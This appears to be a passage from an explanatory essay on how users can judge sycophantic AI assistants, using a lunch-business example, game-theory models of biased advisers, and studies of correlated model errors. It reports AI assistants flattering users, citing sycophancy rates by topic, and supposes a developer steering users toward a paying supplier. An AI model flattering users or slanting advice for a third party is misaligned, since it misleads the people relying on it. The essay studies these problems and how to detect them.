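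Hong and colleagues also tested third-person framing, in which the prompt asks the model to reason as a person called Andrew. The model still sees everything the user says, so this differs from hiding the user's opinion. In one test, models had to defend an assigned position while a user repeatedly disagreed without giving reasons. Qwen2.5-7B kept its position for an average of 0.83 out of 5 turns with an ordinary prompt and 4.02 with the Andrew prompt. GPT-4o, which rarely gave in with either prompt, went from 4.67 to 4.83. Hong and colleagues report a gain of up to 63.8%, although some small models improved by more.

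The Andrew prompt had no consistent effect in tests with false assumptions, which are closer to the lunch plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took longer to give in (3.43 turns, up from 2.92), but Llama-3.3-70B gave in sooner (1.73, down from 1.90). *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, also points out that the user in these tests never offers a valid reason to change position, so the scores can't distinguish firmness from stubbornness.

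### Separating the user's evidence from her opinion

The user's opinion may rest on something the assistant doesn't know. If she leaves out both her view of the plan and her contract for cheap deliveries, the assistant may assume the courier's published prices and object for a reason that doesn't apply. She would do better to share the contract but not her opinion. Quoting the contract may also work better than vouching for it, since Shapira and colleagues found that models sided with an apparently reliable source more often when it contradicted the user in the same prompt.

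Opinion and evidence are sometimes hard to separate. "I've sold lunches here for ten years, and offices want this" is both. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes telling sycophantic shifts from reasonable updating as a central difficulty in sycophancy research.

An interface could help by getting several answers in separate conversations. Suppose the assistant estimates the chance that the lunch plan loses money as follows:

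| What the assistant sees | Its estimate |
|---|---|
| The plan | 70% |
| The plan and the contract | 30% |
| The plan, the contract and the user's opinion | 10% |

The contract lowered the assistant's estimate from 70% to 30%, and her opinion lowered it from 30% to 10%. She should start from 30% and then allow for her own experience, because starting from 10% would count that experience twice. If she saw only the first and last answers, she couldn't tell whether the contract or her opinion had changed the estimate.

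The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a small gap between estimates may be due to chance. The interface would need to repeat each question a few times to check. A user who sees three estimates might also just believe the one she likes.

### Consulting two interested advisers

Krishna and Morgan, in *A model of expertise* (2001), consider a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In that case, letting them rebut each other can reveal the whole truth.

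Two assistants that flatter the user are biased in the same direction. She could give them opposite biases by telling one that the plan is hers and the other that it belongs to a rival she hopes will fail. Approval from the second would then go against its bias, so it would be as informative as an objection from the first. This is an inference from the theory, which assumes that the experts understand the game.

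*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) describes how two experts with the same bias can be made to tell the truth if they report at the same time. In the earlier rating example, the user could announce that she will believe the lower of two ratings. If a plan is worth 0.40 and one assistant says so, the other can't raise her rating by saying 0.52, and it doesn't want to lower it, so neither has a reason to lie. But Battaglini proves that this kind of truthful equilibrium fails if the experts have even a tiny chance of being mistaken. A low rating might then be an error, so the user can't simply believe the lower one, and the assistants again have a reason to exaggerate.

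The published version, Battaglini (2002), shows that it can be much easier to get the truth from biased advisers when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a courier firm and a food supplier both know the local lunch trade. The courier wants the user to offer too many deliveries but doesn't care about the menu, while the supplier wants too lavish a menu but doesn't care about deliveries. The user should believe the courier about the menu and the supplier about deliveries. Each can then influence only the part of the plan it has no reason to distort, so both tell the truth, however strong their biases are.

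The method also works when the biases don't divide neatly by topic, as long as they don't lie along the same line. Two assistants trained to please the same user probably fail that condition, because both lean towards whatever she proposes.

*Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021) shows that experts who can be checked against each other may behave as if they had commitment. Suppose two copies of the earlier prosecutor both choose the investigation that was best for him, and both see the same result. The judge convicts only if both report that it was incriminating. If one prosecutor honestly reports a clean result, the other gains nothing by lying about it, because the judge won't convict.

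This requires that the experts have the same information and that the judge can respond to conflicting reports in a way that leaves neither expert better off for lying. Comparing advisers' answers, like spot-checking, can't deter a deployed assistant from flattering the user. It can still reveal mistakes, but only if the advisers make different ones.

### When two models make the same mistakes

Suppose two assistants each judge claims correctly 90% of the time without seeing the user's opinion, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. Then

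P(both right) = 0.81 + 0.09ρ

P(both wrong) = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

If both say that the user is wrong, the likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

| Correlation of errors ρ | Ratio when both object | Factor added by the second assistant | First assistant's mistakes that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 30 | 3.3 | 72% |
| 0.56 | 14 | 1.6 | 40% |
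| 0.77 | 11 | 1.2 | 21% |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0% |

The 0.56 comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the usual formula for correlated samples, three such judges provide as much independent information as

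3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 judges

Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Strong models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for three Gemini models. Between strong models and small open-weight ones, the correlation was only 0.07. Agreement from a small model that is right only 66% of the time, about the average in this test, would therefore multiply the odds that a 90% accurate assistant's objection is right by roughly 1.5, almost as much as agreement from a second strong model would.

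But more independence doesn't always produce a better vote. When Hossain and colleagues combined five small models with six strong ones, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Other studies find the same problem on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority didn't always choose that answer.

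The 0.77 in the table is the average correlation between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The 0.77 may overstate how alike the models are, because forecasters can have the same errors without making a mistake. For example, two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss.

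A second model is still worth consulting if its errors are different enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) shows that consensus becomes more accurate as the models' errors become less correlated, but that it cannot reveal an error when every model gives the same wrong answer. A developer choosing a second model should measure how much its errors overlap with the first model's instead of relying on the brand. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

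Flattery can also make the models agree. If both assistants see the user's opinion and each independently flatters her in 60% of its replies, their two approvals have a combined ratio of at most 2.25 (1.5 × 1.5). A single approval from an assistant that never saw her opinion has a ratio of 9.

### Reputation and the temptation to use it up

A user could instead judge the assistant by its history. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they can then benefit from exploiting that credibility.

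Suppose a developer earns $5 each time the user consults its assistant and expects 100 more consultations, so her trust is worth $500 to the developer. If a supplier offers to pay for steering her towards an unsuitable oven, an unscrupulous developer will turn down $50 but accept $800. Until it gets an offer above $500, its assistant gives the same accurate answers as an honest developer's. So if the user was 70% sure that the developer was honest, a year of good advice about small matters should leave her at 70%.

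In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) show that when an adviser's information is imperfect, an opportunist can mislead people repeatedly without ever being fully found out, because deliberate distortions can pass for honest mistakes. If an honest assistant is wrong 10% of the time and a slanted one 15%, a user who checks 50 answers would expect about five mistakes from the honest assistant and seven or eight from the slanted one. But the honest assistant would make eight or more mistakes in about 12% of such samples.

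With AI assistants, the developer is the one with a reputation, and it can use up that reputation by releasing a new version under the old name.

### What a useful record would contain

A record should show how often people were wrong when the assistant told them so, by topic and by how confident the assistant said it was. An invented record for the lunch-plan assistant might look like this:

| Topic | Assistant's stated confidence | Objections checked | User was wrong | 95% interval |
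|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs and prices | 90% or more | 200 | 88% | 83–92% |
| Costs and prices | 60–89% | 120 | 65% | 56–73% |
| Customer demand | 90% or more | 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Customer demand | 60–89% | 8 | 50% | 22–78% |

If this assistant says it is 90% sure that the price doesn't cover the costs, the user should take the objection seriously. If it is equally sure that offices won't pay $12, she has much less reason to believe it, given its record, and the sample is too small to show whether its objections about demand are more accurate than chance. A combined figure of 78% for all 348 objections would hide this difference.

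Sycophancy varies by topic too. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A record should also show how often users were right when the assistant agreed, and how often it objected to right claims and to wrong ones. It should leave out objections made when users asked the assistant to play devil's advocate.

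Missing outcomes can badly distort such a record. Suppose the assistant objects to 100 plans, of which 60 are flawed. Users abandon 48 of the flawed plans and 16 of the sound ones, and nobody learns what would have happened to them. Of the 36 plans that go ahead, 12 fail, so the assistant seems to have been right only 33% of the time, when its true rate is 60%. Its record looks worse as users get better at heeding its correct objections.

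An honest display would show that 64 outcomes are unknown, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 76%. That range is wide but not misleading. Objections that come with checkable evidence, such as a courier's price list, leave fewer outcomes unknown.

A record also goes out of date when the developer changes the model, so it should name the version it describes and start again with each new one. The developer needn't wait years for new results, because it can test the new version on old plans whose outcomes are known. These results would make the new version look better than it is if it had seen the outcomes in training, so the developer should keep some cases private.

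Showing the assistant's confidence beside each objection helps only if people use it well. Without a track record, "90% sure" is cheap talk. When the invented assistant said it was 90% sure, it was right 88% of the time about costs but 60% of the time about demand. Track records helped receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's 2015 disclosure experiment, but that experiment had no AI and no confidence ratings, so it is only indirect evidence about assistants.

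A test of displayed confidence would have to include both correct and mistaken objections. Suppose users normally act on 60% of correct objections and 40% of mistaken ones, and the display raises these figures to 80% and 60%. The assistant has become more persuasive, but its users are no better at telling correct objections from mistaken ones. If the figures were 80% and 20%, the display would be helping users decide which objections to act on.
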